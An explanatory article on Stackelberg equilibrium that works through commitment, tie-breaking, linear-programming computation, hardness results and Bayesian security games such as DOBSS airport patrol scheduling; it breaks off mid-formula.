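# Stackelberg equilibrium: how it is computed, and its use in security games and in learning against adaptive adversaries

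## What is a Stackelberg equilibrium, and how does it differ from a Nash equilibrium?

In game theory, a Stackelberg equilibrium describes a game in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, sees it and chooses the reply that is best for him. The leader can predict this reply, so she commits to the strategy that leaves her best off once he has responded. For example, an airport police force that sets the odds of a patrol at each terminal is a leader, and an attacker who watches the patrols before choosing a terminal is a follower. A Nash equilibrium instead describes a game in which the players choose at the same time, so neither can react to the other.

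The concept is named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. His 1934 book, published in English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2011), analysed a duopoly, a market with two sellers, in which one firm sets its output and the other adjusts. According to Wako and Ohta's *Bowley Duopoly under Vertical Relations*, he doubted that such a market could settle, because the follower earns less than the leader and each firm would keep fighting to lead. Later theorists mostly set that struggle aside and assumed from the outset that one player can commit and the other cannot.

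### Payoffs, strategies and best responses

A game with two choices for each player is enough to show the difference between the two concepts. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm used the one below in 2006, in the paper that began the study of computing optimal commitments. The leader chooses a row, Top or Bottom, and the follower chooses a column, Left or Right. Each cell of the payoff matrix lists the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

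| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome. A pure strategy is a single action, such as Top. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, such as Top with probability 0.3 and Bottom with probability 0.7. Players judge a mixed strategy by its expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. If the leader uses that mixture and the follower plays Right, her expected payoff is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.3 and his is 0.7.

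A best response is an action that gives a player the highest expected payoff against what the other player does. The follower's best response to Top is Left, which gives him a payoff of 1 instead of 0. His best response to Bottom is Right, which also gives him 1 instead of 0. Top gives the leader exactly 1 more than Bottom in either column, which means that Top strictly dominates Bottom.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. Let L(x, y) and F(x, y) be the expected payoffs of the leader and the follower when she plays x and he plays y. The pair (x, y) is a Nash equilibrium if L(x, y) ≥ L(x′, y) for every other leader strategy x′, and F(x, y) ≥ F(x, y′) for every other follower strategy y′. The matrix game has only one Nash equilibrium. The leader never has a reason to play Bottom, so she plays Top, and the follower, who can work this out,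 plays Left. The leader gets 2 and the follower gets 1.

This outcome is worse for the leader than Bottom and Right, where the leader would get 3 and the follower would still get 1. Players who move simultaneously cannot reach that cell, though, because a leader who expected Right would switch to Top and get 4, and the follower knows this.

### What commitment changes

If the leader instead chooses Bottom first, publicly and irrevocably, the follower gets 0 from Left and 1 from Right. The follower therefore plays Right, and the leader earns 3. She gains by giving up the option of playing her dominant action.

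Announcing the plan would not have been enough. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, shows this with the same game (his version lowers each of the leader's payoffs by 1, which changes nobody's choices). A leader who merely says she will play Bottom can still gain one unit by playing Top instead, whatever the follower has done. The follower anticipates this, ignores the announcement and plays Left, so the leader's payoff is 2 again.

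The leader can get more than 3 by committing to a mixed strategy. Let p be the probability that she plays Bottom. Left gives the follower an expected payoff of 1 − p, because he gets a positive payoff there only against Top, and Right gives him p. He plays Left when p is below one half and Right when it is above. The leader wants to play Top as often as she can while still getting him to play Right.

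| Probability of Bottom | Follower's payoff from Left | Follower's payoff from Right | His reply | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Left | 2 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.49 | Left | 1.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | either | 3.5 with Right, 1.5 with Left |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.51 | Right | 3.49 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | Right | 3.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Right | 3 |

The best she can hope for is to play each of her two actions half the time and have the follower choose Right, which gives her 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5. Part of this gain comes from the follower, whose expected payoff falls to 0.5 from the 1 he got both in the Nash equilibrium and under the commitment to Bottom.

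If the leader mixes half and half and the follower plays Right, the result is not a Nash equilibrium, because the leader could earn 4 by playing Top every time against Right. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy while the other's stays fixed. A Stackelberg leader instead considers how the follower would respond to her change. If she switched to Top, he would switch to Left and she would earn only 2, so she keeps the half-and-half mix.

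The leader's payoff depends on what the follower sees before he moves. Suppose she tosses a coin, commits to Top on heads and Bottom on tails, and lets him see the result first. He plays Left after heads and Right after tails, so she earns 2 or 3, averaging 2.5. Changing the coin's odds cannot raise her average above 3. She reaches 3.5 only if the follower knows the odds but has to act before he learns how the coin landed. In the airport example, the attacker may know that guards stand at a terminal on half of all mornings, but he must not know whether they will be there this morning.

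### Ties, and two versions of the definition

When the leader mixes exactly half and half, the follower is indifferent between Left and Right. The leader gets 3.5 if the follower plays Right and 1.5 if he plays Left, so a definition of Stackelberg equilibrium has to specify how the follower breaks ties.

For any commitment x, let BR(x) be the set of follower actions that are best responses to x. It is enough to consider his pure actions, since the payoff from a mixture is only an average of theirs. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, define an equilibrium as a commitment together with a response function f, a rule that names the follower's reply to every commitment the leader might make. Two conditions hold in every version:

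- f(x) belongs to BR(x) for every x, so the follower always replies optimally, even to commitments the leader never makes;
- the leader's actual commitment gives her at least as high a payoff L(x, f(x)) as any other x would.

In a **strong Stackelberg equilibrium**, f(x) is also the action in BR(x) that is best for the leader, so her payoff is the maximum of L(x, j) over all x and all j in BR(x). In a **weak Stackelberg equilibrium**, f(x) is the action in BR(x) that is worst for her. Researchers generally use the strong version, and "Stackelberg equilibrium" without an adjective refers to it. The leader's payoff in a strong Stackelberg equilibrium is the Stackelberg value, which is 3.5 in the matrix game.

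The weak version may not exist, though it seems more prudent. Under pessimistic tie-breaking, the leader earns only 1.5 if she puts exactly one half on Bottom, so she wants to put slightly more than one half on it. She gets 3.49 with 0.51 and 3.499 with 0.501, and she can always do better by moving closer to one half. Her payoff can get arbitrarily close to 3.5 but never reach it, so no commitment is optimal. The strong version always has an optimum because the set of commitments to which a given action is a best response is closed, so it includes the boundary where ties occur.

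The usual defence of favourable tie-breaking is that the leader can get the reply she wants without relying on the follower's goodwill. She can change her strategy slightly so that this reply becomes strictly better for him, and lose almost nothing. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) adopts this view, on which the assumption serves only to make the optimum well defined. The defence holds in the matrix game, where playing Bottom with probability 0.501 guarantees the leader 3.499 against any rational follower.

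Shading the leader's mix to break a tie does not work in every game. Suppose the matrix has a third column, Middle, that gives the follower 0.5 whatever the leader does and gives the leader 10. Middle is a best response only when the leader plays exactly half and half, where it ties with Left and Right. In the strong equilibrium, the follower chooses Middle and the leader gets 10. But any shading, in either direction, makes Left or Right strictly better for the follower, so the leader can guarantee only a payoff just short of 3.5.

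Guo and colleagues show that the same thing can happen in models of guard deployment, where it matters more because ties are common. A defender who spreads her guards efficiently tends to leave the attacker indifferent among several targets. In their example, one guard protects four targets and must follow one of four permitted schedules. Under the strong equilibrium, the defender expects a payoff of −1/3. Strategies close to it guarantee her no more than −2/3, while a quite different strategy guarantees almost −1/2. A defender who relied on the strong equilibrium would therefore choose the wrong strategy as well as expect too much from it. Guo and colleagues propose an alternative, the inducible Stackelberg equilibrium, which ranks strategies by the payoff the leader can guarantee through small adjustments. It always exists, and it coincides with the strong equilibrium in games where the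 leader has enough freedom to adjust.

### When the power to commit helps

A leader who can commit to any mixed strategy never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium. Korzhyk and colleagues argue that the leader could commit to the strategy she plays in the Nash equilibrium. The follower would then choose whichever of his best responses is best for her. His Nash equilibrium action is one of those best responses, so she gets at least her Nash payoff, and her optimal commitment is at least as good.

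The result extends to correlated equilibrium, a looser arrangement in which a mediator draws a pair of actions at random and privately recommends to each player their part, and both find it worthwhile to obey. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that commitment gives the leader at least as high a payoff as correlated equilibrium does. For games where ties complicate the result, they compared whole sets of equilibrium payoffs. Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, found an easier proof of the basic result. Commitment removes the requirement that the leader find the mediator's recommendation worth obeying, and removing a constraint cannot lower her best payoff.

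The argument depends on the leader being able to commit to her Nash strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to play each action one third of the time, which earns 0 on average if a win counts 1 and a loss −1. A leader who has to commit to a pure strategy cannot do this, and she loses every round; if she commits to paper, for example, the follower plays scissors. Having to commit to a single action can therefore be worse for the leader than not committing, which helps explain why the literature on patrols and inspections deals almost entirely with mixed strategies.

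Partial commitment carries a similar risk. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) studies leaders who commit by choosing from a given collection of sets of actions. For example, a firm might promise to keep its output within some range. If the available sets divide the possible outputs into consecutive intervals, the leader's payoff lies between what she would earn by moving simultaneously and what she would earn with full commitment. With other collections of sets, she can earn less than her worst payoff from simultaneous play.

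There is one large class of games in which none of this makes a difference to the leader who can mix. In a zero-sum game one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the follower's best response is always the action that hurts the leader most. Her optimal commitment is then her maximin strategy, the one whose worst case is best:

maximum over x of the minimum over j of L(x, j).

In a two-player zero-sum game, the Stackelberg, Nash and minimax approaches all recommend the same strategies to the leader. The follower's best response to any commitment is the one that minimizes her payoff, so she commits to a maximin strategy, which guarantees her the highest possible payoff. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that this payoff equals the lowest one to which the follower can hold her with a mixed strategy of his own. In a Nash equilibrium, the leader therefore also plays a maximin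 strategy, and the follower plays a minimax strategy, which holds her to that payoff. Tie-breaking doesn't matter either, because two actions that are equally good for the follower are equally bad for the leader. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a leader who may mix freely plays each move with probability one third and loses nothing by announcing this.

The matrix game is different because the players' interests partly overlap. The follower only wants to match Left with Top and Right with Bottom, not to hurt the leader, and she profits by steering his choice.

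### What the model takes for granted

The leader gains from commitment only under conditions that real situations may not meet. The follower has to see the probabilities in the leader's strategy. If he could not see them in the matrix game and expected Top, he would play Left, and the leader's half-and-half mix would earn her 1.5, less than she gets without trying to commit. This problem arises in practice when attackers cannot watch the guards.

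The leader must also be unable to back out, and with a mixed strategy she is repeatedly tempted to. Whenever the coin lands on Bottom, she would earn 4 by playing Top but only 3 by playing Bottom. The follower cannot detect the switch from one round, since a fair coin gives Top half the time anyway. The promised odds are believable only if there is a long record of play or a mechanism she does not control makes the draw.

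The leader needs to know the follower's payoffs because she has to predict his reply. If she chooses a strategy that she believes leaves him indifferent, a small error about his payoffs can greatly reduce hers. Suppose she believes that Right against Bottom is worth 1 to him, but it is really worth 0.9. If she plays Bottom with probability 0.5, he expects 0.5 from Left and 0.45 from Right, so he plays Left and she gets 1.5 instead of the 3.5 she expected. If she had played Bottom with probability 0.55, he would have played Right even with the lower payoff, and she would have received only 0.05 less than 3.5.

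The follower, by contrast, can ignore the leader's payoffs except to break ties, because, as Korzhyk and colleagues point out, he observes her strategy before responding. In a simultaneous game he would have to infer her strategy from her payoffs, as the follower in the matrix game does when he reasons that nobody would play Bottom. Korzhyk and colleagues consider the requirement that the follower know the leader's payoffs the harder one to justify, and suggest that this may be part of why security agencies have adopted the Stackelberg model.

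### A concept of its own, or a longer game?

Arguably, "Stackelberg" names a kind of game rather than a new equilibrium concept. The game is the original one with an opening move added, in which the leader picks a strategy and the follower observes it. The Stackelberg outcome is a subgame perfect Nash equilibrium of this sequential game, meaning that the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points they never reach.

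Conitzer accepts the equivalence, and he finds the tree entirely reasonable when the leader commits to a pure strategy. The matrix game then has an opening move with two branches and can be solved by reasoning backwards from the end. He argues for a separate concept because of mixed commitment, where the opening move has infinitely many branches, one for each distribution, so no computer can store the tree. Rounding the probabilities to whole percentages makes the tree finite, but a leader with ten actions still has more than four trillion distributions to choose from. Working directly from the payoff matrix avoids the tree, and for two players it leads to an exact method whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

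He also gives a theoretical reason. In zero-sum games the optimal commitment is the maximin strategy, so optimal commitment can be seen as an extension of von Neumann's idea to games with partly shared interests, just as legitimately as Nash equilibrium can. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) lends this some historical support by recounting that von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern themselves used commitment to explain the maximin and minimax values. Someone who knows the Stackelberg solution only as the solution to a larger game tree could easily miss its connection to von Neumann's work.

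The computational reason is more persuasive, since it identifies something that people can do with one description and not with the other. Still, the tree helps explain the tie-breaking rule. In the matrix game, the follower is indifferent between his replies only when the leader mixes exactly half and half. If he played Left there, the leader would have no best opening move, because she would always want to move a little closer to one half. He plays Right in the only subgame perfect equilibrium, so in this game the favourable tie-break follows from requiring that an equilibrium exist.

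## How is the best commitment computed in a two-player game?

The follower has finitely many actions, and at least one of them is always a best response to the leader's commitment. The leader can therefore find her best commitment by considering his actions one at a time. For each action, she finds the strategy that earns her the most among those that make the action a best response for him. She then chooses the strategy that earns the most overall. Conitzer and Sandholm gave this method in their 2006 paper, and it is still the standard one.

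### One linear program for each reply

Let xᵢ be the probability that the leader plays row i, and let j be the action she wants the follower to play. Her best strategy for getting j solves this problem:

- maximise Σᵢ xᵢ L(i, j),
- subject to Σᵢ xᵢ F(i, j) ≥ Σᵢ xᵢ F(i, k) for every other follower action k,
- with every xᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ xᵢ = 1.

The first line is her expected payoff if he plays j. The second makes j at least as good for him as any other action, and the third makes the xᵢ probabilities. Each line only adds up unknowns multiplied by known numbers, so this is a linear program, the problem of maximising a linear function under linear constraints. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. If the follower has n actions, the leader solves n programs, one for each action.

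The matrix game needs two programs, one for each follower action. Let p again be the probability that the leader plays Bottom. If she wants the follower to play Left, she earns 2(1 − p) + p = 2 − p, and Left is a best response only if 1 − p ≥ p, so p can be at most one half. Her payoff falls as p rises, so she sets p = 0 and earns 2. If she wants him to play Right, she earns 4(1 − p) + 3p = 4 − p, and Right is a best response only if p is at least one half. Her payoff again falls as p rises, so she sets p to one half and earns 3.5. This is more than 2, so her best commitment is to play Bottom with probability one half.

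Some programs have no solution. If one of the follower's actions is always worse for him than another, no leader strategy makes it a best response, so the leader skips that program. At least one program must have a solution, because the follower has a best response to every leader strategy.

The constraints already include the favourable tie-break, since they require only that j be at least as good for the follower as the alternatives. A leader who doesn't want to rely on it can require j to beat every other action by a margin ε. In the matrix game she then needs p ≥ (1 + ε)/2 for the follower to play Right, and she earns 3.5 − ε/2, so a margin of 0.1 lowers her payoff by 0.05.

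The method also copes with leaders who can do more than choose a strategy. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, for instance, adds promised payments. In its opening example the leader can pay the follower if a particular outcome occurs:

| He plays | Her payoff from Top | Her payoff from Bottom | His payoff against Top | His payoff against Bottom |
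|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Middle** | −1 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| **Right** | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Without payments, the most she can get is 0, by playing Bottom, to which he responds with Middle. Suppose she wants him to play Left instead. Let x be the probability that she plays Top and t the payment he can expect if he plays Left. He gets t from Left, 2 − 4x from Middle and 1 − x from Right, and she gets 2 − 3x − t if he plays Left. Adding t as an unknown keeps the program linear. Its solution is x = 1/3 and t = 2/3, which makes his three actions equally good and earns her 1/3. She can deliver the payment by promising him one unit whenever the outcome is Bottom and Left, which happens two thirds of the time if he plays Left.

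### Why the follower ends up indifferent

The geometry of the problem explains why the solutions above leave the follower indifferent. With two actions, the leader's mixed strategies form a line segment with a pure strategy at each end. With three, they form a triangle whose corners are the pure strategies, and with more, they form the equivalent shape in higher dimensions. The strategies that make a given follower action a best response form a region of this shape. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, because it is defined by linear constraints. Together the regions cover the whole shape, and they meet where the follower is indifferent. In the matrix game, Left is a best response when p is at most one half and Right is a best response when p is at least one half, so the two regions meet at the middle of the segment.

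Within one region the follower's reply does not change, so the leader's payoff is linear in her strategy and reaches its maximum at a corner. Some corners are pure strategies. Any other corner must lie on the border with another region. If the follower had only one best response there, the leader could shift her mixture slightly in either of two opposite directions without changing his reply. Since her payoff is linear, one of the two shifts would leave her at least as well off, so the point would not be a unique optimum.

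If the leader's optimal commitment is unique and mixes k actions, the follower has at least k best responses to it, because k − 1 ties between responses are needed to determine k probabilities that add up to 1. When a patrol schedule computed this way mixes many actions, it therefore relies on the follower to break many ties in the leader's favor.

Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call a strong Stackelberg equilibrium unstable if the follower has another best response to the leader's strategy that gives the leader strictly less. They fix the follower's payoffs and draw the leader's at random from any continuous distribution. With probability one, the leader then has a single optimal commitment, and if it is mixed, it is unstable. If the follower's payoffs are also random, a pure optimum is stable with probability one.

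The proof uses the corners of the regions. These depend only on the follower's payoffs, so the list of candidate commitments is finite and does not depend on the leader's randomly drawn payoffs. At a mixed optimum the follower has at least two best responses. The leader's payoffs from any two of them are weighted sums of different random numbers, so they are equal with probability zero.

The smallest example in *Pure or Unstable* gives the follower the same payoffs as the matrix game. Let the leader's payoffs be a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. If her optimum is to play each row half the time, it is stable only when a + c = b + d. In the matrix game these sums are 3 and 7, so her payoff is 1.5 or 3.5, depending on which of his two best responses the follower chooses. If the follower's payoffs stay fixed and the leader's four payoffs are independent and uniform over the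 same range, a short integral shows that the optimum is mixed with probability 19/48, or about 40%.

Bulinski and colleagues also bound how often the loss is small. When the leader's payoffs are drawn uniformly between −W and W, the probability that the optimum is mixed and a bad tie-break lowers her payoff by no more than Δ is at most a constant times Δ/W. The constant grows with the number of corners, which can rise exponentially with the number of actions, so the bound is informative mainly for small games.

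Von Stengel and Zamir had earlier proved that in almost all games, even if the follower breaks ties against the leader, she can get arbitrarily close to the best payoff she would get if he broke them in her favour. The exceptions require exact coincidences among the payoffs, as in the matrix game with the extra column Middle, where the leader hoped for 10 and could guarantee only about 3.5. Middle paid the follower exactly 0.5, so its region was a single point. If it paid him 0.51, its region would run from p = 0.49 to p = 0.51, and the leader could secure her 10 by staying inside. If it paid 0.49, he would never play it.

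A leader facing a perfectly rational follower loses almost nothing to instability, since she can move slightly away from the corner. A follower who is only nearly rational is a bigger problem. If she plays Bottom with probability 0.501, he loses just 0.002 by playing Left instead of Right, but her payoff drops from 3.499 to 1.499. Bulinski and colleagues conclude that leaders should be sceptical of any optimal commitment that needs real randomisation. That advice is sound where the follower's payoffs or rationality are in doubt, but it relies on a theorem about randomly drawn payoffs, and payoffs in real conflicts have structure. As they note, every strong Stackelberg equilibrium in a zero-sum game is stable, including those that require mixing.

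*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that in a game without special ties, if the optimal commitment is pure, it and the follower's best response form a Nash equilibrium. The follower strictly prefers his best response, so the leader could mix in a little of any other row without changing his reply. If some other row earned her more against that reply, mixing it in would raise her payoff, and the pure commitment would not be optimal. Committing to Bottom in the matrix game is not a counterexample because it earns 3, less than the 3.5 that the best mixture earns. Together, these theorems mean that in almost all games where the optimal commitment earns the leader more than her best Nash equilibrium does, that commitment is mixed and unstable.

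### Merging the programs

Solving a separate program for each reply is not the only way to do the calculation. Conitzer and Korzhyk combined them into one. Their unknowns are the probabilities p(i, j) of every pair of actions, with i the leader's and j the follower's:

- maximise Σᵢⱼ p(i, j) L(i, j),
- subject to Σᵢ p(i, j) F(i, j) ≥ Σᵢ p(i, j) F(i, k) for every pair of follower actions j and k,
- with every p(i, j) ≥ 0 and all of them adding up to 1.

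These unknowns describe a leader who commits to a distribution over pairs (i, j), rather than only to a mixture of her own actions. She announces the distribution, draws a pair from it, plays i, and recommends j to the follower without telling him i. The constraints ensure that, given his updated beliefs about i after hearing j, no other action k gives him a higher expected payoff than j.

In principle this lets her use recommendations to give the follower information, but with two players that doesn't help her. The leader who let the follower see her coin in the matrix game was in effect putting probability 0.5 on Top with Left, which gives her 2, and 0.5 on Bottom with Right, which gives her 3. She does better to put all the probability on the second pair, and then, still recommending Right, to adjust her mixture of Top and Bottom until she reaches 3.5.

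Conitzer and Korzhyk prove that some optimal solution uses a single recommendation. Given any optimal solution, the leader can take the recommendation with the highest average payoff, scale up its probabilities in proportion until they sum to one, and set all the others to zero. The constraints for that recommendation still hold, since scaling multiplies both sides by the same number, and her payoff cannot fall. With only one column in use, the merged program reduces to one of the original programs, so it gives the right answer.

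One comparison of the two methods used computer-generated games with 50 actions per player, 50 games from each of many families. For games of this size, the usual method solves 50 linear programs with 50 unknowns each, and the merged method solves one with 2,500. The merged method was generally much faster, possibly because a solver working on the whole problem at once can discard unpromising replies early. It was slower only on random zero-sum games. In preliminary tests on larger games, the merged method scaled less well, perhaps because it needs more memory.

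### Why commitment beats correlated equilibrium

The merged program makes von Stengel and Zamir's comparison with correlated equilibrium easy to prove. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of actions from a distribution p(i, j) and privately tells each player their own action, and neither player gains by disobeying. Every Nash equilibrium corresponds to a correlated equilibrium in which the two actions are drawn independently.

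The conditions on p are the constraints of the merged program, plus a matching set for the leader. For every pair of her actions i and h,

Σⱼ p(i, j) L(i, j) ≥ Σⱼ p(i, j) L(h, j).

A leader who commits drops this second set, so she maximises the same payoff under fewer constraints and does at least as well.

In the matrix game, the extra constraints reduce the leader's payoff from 3.5 to 2. A leader told to play Bottom would always gain 1 by playing Top instead, so no correlated equilibrium can recommend Bottom to her. If she always plays Top, the follower will accept only the recommendation Left. The only correlated equilibrium is therefore Top and Left with certainty, which gives her 2. The follower's constraints are the same in both calculations, so the whole difference of 1.5 comes from the leader giving up the right to disobey.

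### As hard as linear programming

Finding the optimal commitment is as hard as linear programming, because Conitzer and Sandholm's 2006 paper shows how to turn linear programs into games. The construction starts with any linear program whose unknowns are non-negative and add up to 1. (Any program whose unknowns have a known upper bound can be put into this form by rescaling and adding one spare unknown.) The leader has one row for each unknown. The follower has a column called Accept, which pays him 0 and pays the leader the amounts she wants to maximise. He also has one column for each constraint, which pays him the amount by which the leader's mixture violates that constraint and pays her less than she could ever get under Accept. He will accept only if no constraint is violated, so the leader has to solve the linear program to get her best payoff.

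A small case shows the construction at work. Suppose the aim is to maximise 2x₁ + x₂ subject to 2x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, with x₁ + x₂ = 1. The game is:

| | Accept | Object |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| **Row 2** | 1, 0 | 0, −1 |

The follower's expected payoff from Object is 2x₁ − x₂, so he accepts only if x₁ is at most 1/3. The leader wants to play Row 1 as often as possible while he still accepts, so she plays Row 1 with probability 1/3 and Row 2 with probability 2/3. This commitment solves the linear program and earns her 4/3.

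The two problems are therefore equally hard, up to polynomial factors, and progress on one carries over to the other. Researchers had known since Leonid Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method that linear programs take polynomial time, but the number of arithmetic operations could grow with the number of digits in the data, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* The most recent progress came on 24 November 2026, when OpenAI released the papers that Kalai (2026) describes in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. One of them gives a strongly polynomial algorithm, whose number of operations depends only on how many unknowns and constraints there are. Applied to each of the leader's linear programs, it finds an optimal commitment in a number of operations that depends only on the dimensions of the payoff matrix.

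### Why a Nash equilibrium is harder to find

Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game. Finding an optimal commitment is easier because one only has to guess the follower's reply, and a follower with 50 actions has 50 possible replies. In a Nash equilibrium both players may mix, and each player's probabilities must keep the other willing to mix. If we knew which set of actions each player used, a linear program could find the probabilities, but with 50 actions each there are more than 10³⁰ possible pairs of sets.

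There are better methods than trying them all, but theorists have strong reasons to think that none runs in polynomial time on every game. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, proved that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is complete for PPAD. This is the class of search problems in which a solution must exist for the same kind of reason that a path with one end must have another, although the path may be far too long to follow. Goldberg (2011), in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, lists finding market equilibria and dividing a cake without envy as other examples. A complete problem is one of the hardest in its class, so a fast method for finding Nash equilibria would give fast methods for every problem in PPAD.

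The label NP-complete does not fit the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that NP is a class of yes-or-no questions, and the answer to "does this game have a Nash equilibrium?" is always yes.

According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game remains PPAD-complete even if each player may be able to gain up to a small amount ε by deviating, where ε shrinks only as fast as one over a polynomial in the number of actions. The hard games do not seem to be isolated cases. Chen and colleagues also show that no algorithm is fast on average over small random changes to a game's payoffs, unless every problem in PPAD has a fast randomised algorithm. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) builds on these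 results, and *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) derives a new hardness result from the difficulty of approximating a two-player Nash equilibrium.

Finding the Nash equilibrium that is best for a leader who cannot commit is harder still. Conitzer and Korzhyk note that this problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known. They also note that no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate the best payoff unless every problem in that class has one. The optimal commitment gives the leader at least as high a payoff as that equilibrium, and she can compute it by solving one linear program for each of the follower's actions.

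## What makes the computation hard in richer games?

When the leader knows the follower's payoffs, she has to solve only one linear program for each of his possible replies. Often she knows only that he is one of several types, each with its own payoffs, and how likely each type is. Airport police, for example, may face a professional smuggler or an impulsive thief, and they have to set their patrol odds before they find out which. A game in which chance draws the follower's type is called a Bayesian Stackelberg game. The leader commits to one mixed strategy, and whichever type turns up plays his own best response to it.

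Suppose that in the matrix game the follower is, with probability b, a reluctant type who gets only 1/3 from playing Right against Bottom. This type plays Right only if the leader plays Bottom with probability at least 3/4, whereas the ordinary type needs only 1/2. If the leader plays Bottom with probability 1/2, she earns 3.5 from the ordinary type and 1.5 from the reluctant type, for an average of 3.5 − 2b. If she plays it with probability 3/4, both types play Right and she earns 3.25, which is better once b exceeds 1/8.

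To find this answer with linear programs, she needs one program for each combination of replies, because the types can respond differently to the same strategy. Two types with two actions each give four combinations. Six types with 10 actions each give a million, and every extra type multiplies the number by 10.

Many of these combinations may be impossible. In the example, no strategy makes the reluctant type play Right and the ordinary type play Left. If the leader has only two actions, her strategies form a line segment. Each type changes his reply at a few points along it, and her optimum lies at one of those points or at an end. For any fixed number of leader actions, the number of possible combinations grows only polynomially with the number of types. The computation becomes hard when the number of leader actions and the number of follower types both grow.

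### Why types make the problem NP-hard

Conitzer and Sandholm (2006) proved that finding the optimal commitment is NP-hard in Bayesian games and in games with three players. The complexity table in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) still lists both results.

A reduction from the independent set problem shows where the difficulty comes from. That problem, which is NP-hard, is to find the largest set of nodes in a network with no links between them. For a network of n nodes, the leader has one row for each node and the follower has one type for each node, with all types equally likely. Type v can accept or refuse. Accepting gives him 1 if the leader plays row v, −1 if she plays the row of a node linked to v, and 0 otherwise. Refusing always gives him 1/n. The leader gets 1 if he accepts and 0 if he refuses.

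Type v accepts only if the probability of row v exceeds the combined probability of the linked rows by at least 1/n. Two linked nodes cannot both meet this condition, so the types who accept always form an independent set. The leader can get all the types in any independent set to accept by mixing evenly over its rows. Her best payoff is therefore the size of the largest independent set divided by n, and computing it solves the network problem. In a chain of three nodes, for example, she plays each end half the time and earns 2/3.

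Independent set is also very hard to approximate, and this hardness carries over to the leader's problem. In *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala (2009) proved that with τ follower types and non-negative leader payoffs, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee the leader even a fraction 1/τ^(1−ε) of her optimum, for any constant ε > 0, unless P = NP. This holds even when the follower has only two actions.

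A crude method nearly reaches the limit. The leader picks one of the τ follower types uniformly at random and plays the commitment that would be optimal against that type alone. With probability 1/τ she has picked the type she actually faces, and then she does at least as well against him as the best overall strategy would. This guarantees her 1/τ of the optimum. With 14 types that is about 7%, so the guarantee is of little practical use.

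The problem is harder still if the leader doesn't know the probabilities of the follower types and wants to maximize her payoff against the worst one. Letchford and colleagues show that it is then NP-hard to distinguish games in which she can guarantee herself 1 against every type from games in which, whatever she commits to, some type holds her to 0. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can therefore guarantee any approximation factor.

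The leader can sometimes avoid the difficulty by asking the follower to report his type. *Generalized Principal-Agency* (2022) considers a leader who prepares a strategy for each possible report, chosen so that the follower gains nothing by lying. Approximation remains as hard as before if she assigns one mixed strategy to each report, but she can find the best scheme in polynomial time if she assigns each report a lottery over mixed strategies. This approach requires a follower who is willing to report, so it suits a regulator dealing with a firm better than police dealing with a smuggler.

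Types can also make a Stackelberg equilibrium harder to compute than a Nash equilibrium, reversing the ranking from the previous section. Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, looks at simple games in which a defender assigns guards to targets and one of several types of attacker chooses where to strike. He reports that finding the optimal commitment is NP-hard in these games. He and his co-authors have an algorithm for Nash equilibrium that seems fast, but they have not been able to prove that it always runs in polynomial time.

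### DOBSS, the solver that people used

Practitioners needed exact answers anyway, and Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, supplied a way to get them for games of moderate size. Their method, DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver), puts the whole problem into a single mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. It went on to become the core of the patrol scheduler at Los Angeles International Airport. The unknowns are:

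- xᵢ, the probability that the leader plays row i;
- q(l, j), which is 1 if type l plays action j and 0 if he doesn't;
- a(l), the highest payoff that type l can get against x.

Let P(l) be the probability of type l, and let Lₗ and Fₗ be the leader's and follower's payoffs when he is that type. The leader maximises Σ P(l) xᵢ q(l, j) Lₗ(i, j) over all l, i and j. Her probabilities add up to 1, each type picks exactly one action, and for every type l and action j

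0 ≤ a(l) − Σᵢ xᵢ Fₗ(i, j) ≤ (1 − q(l, j)) M,

where M is a very large number.

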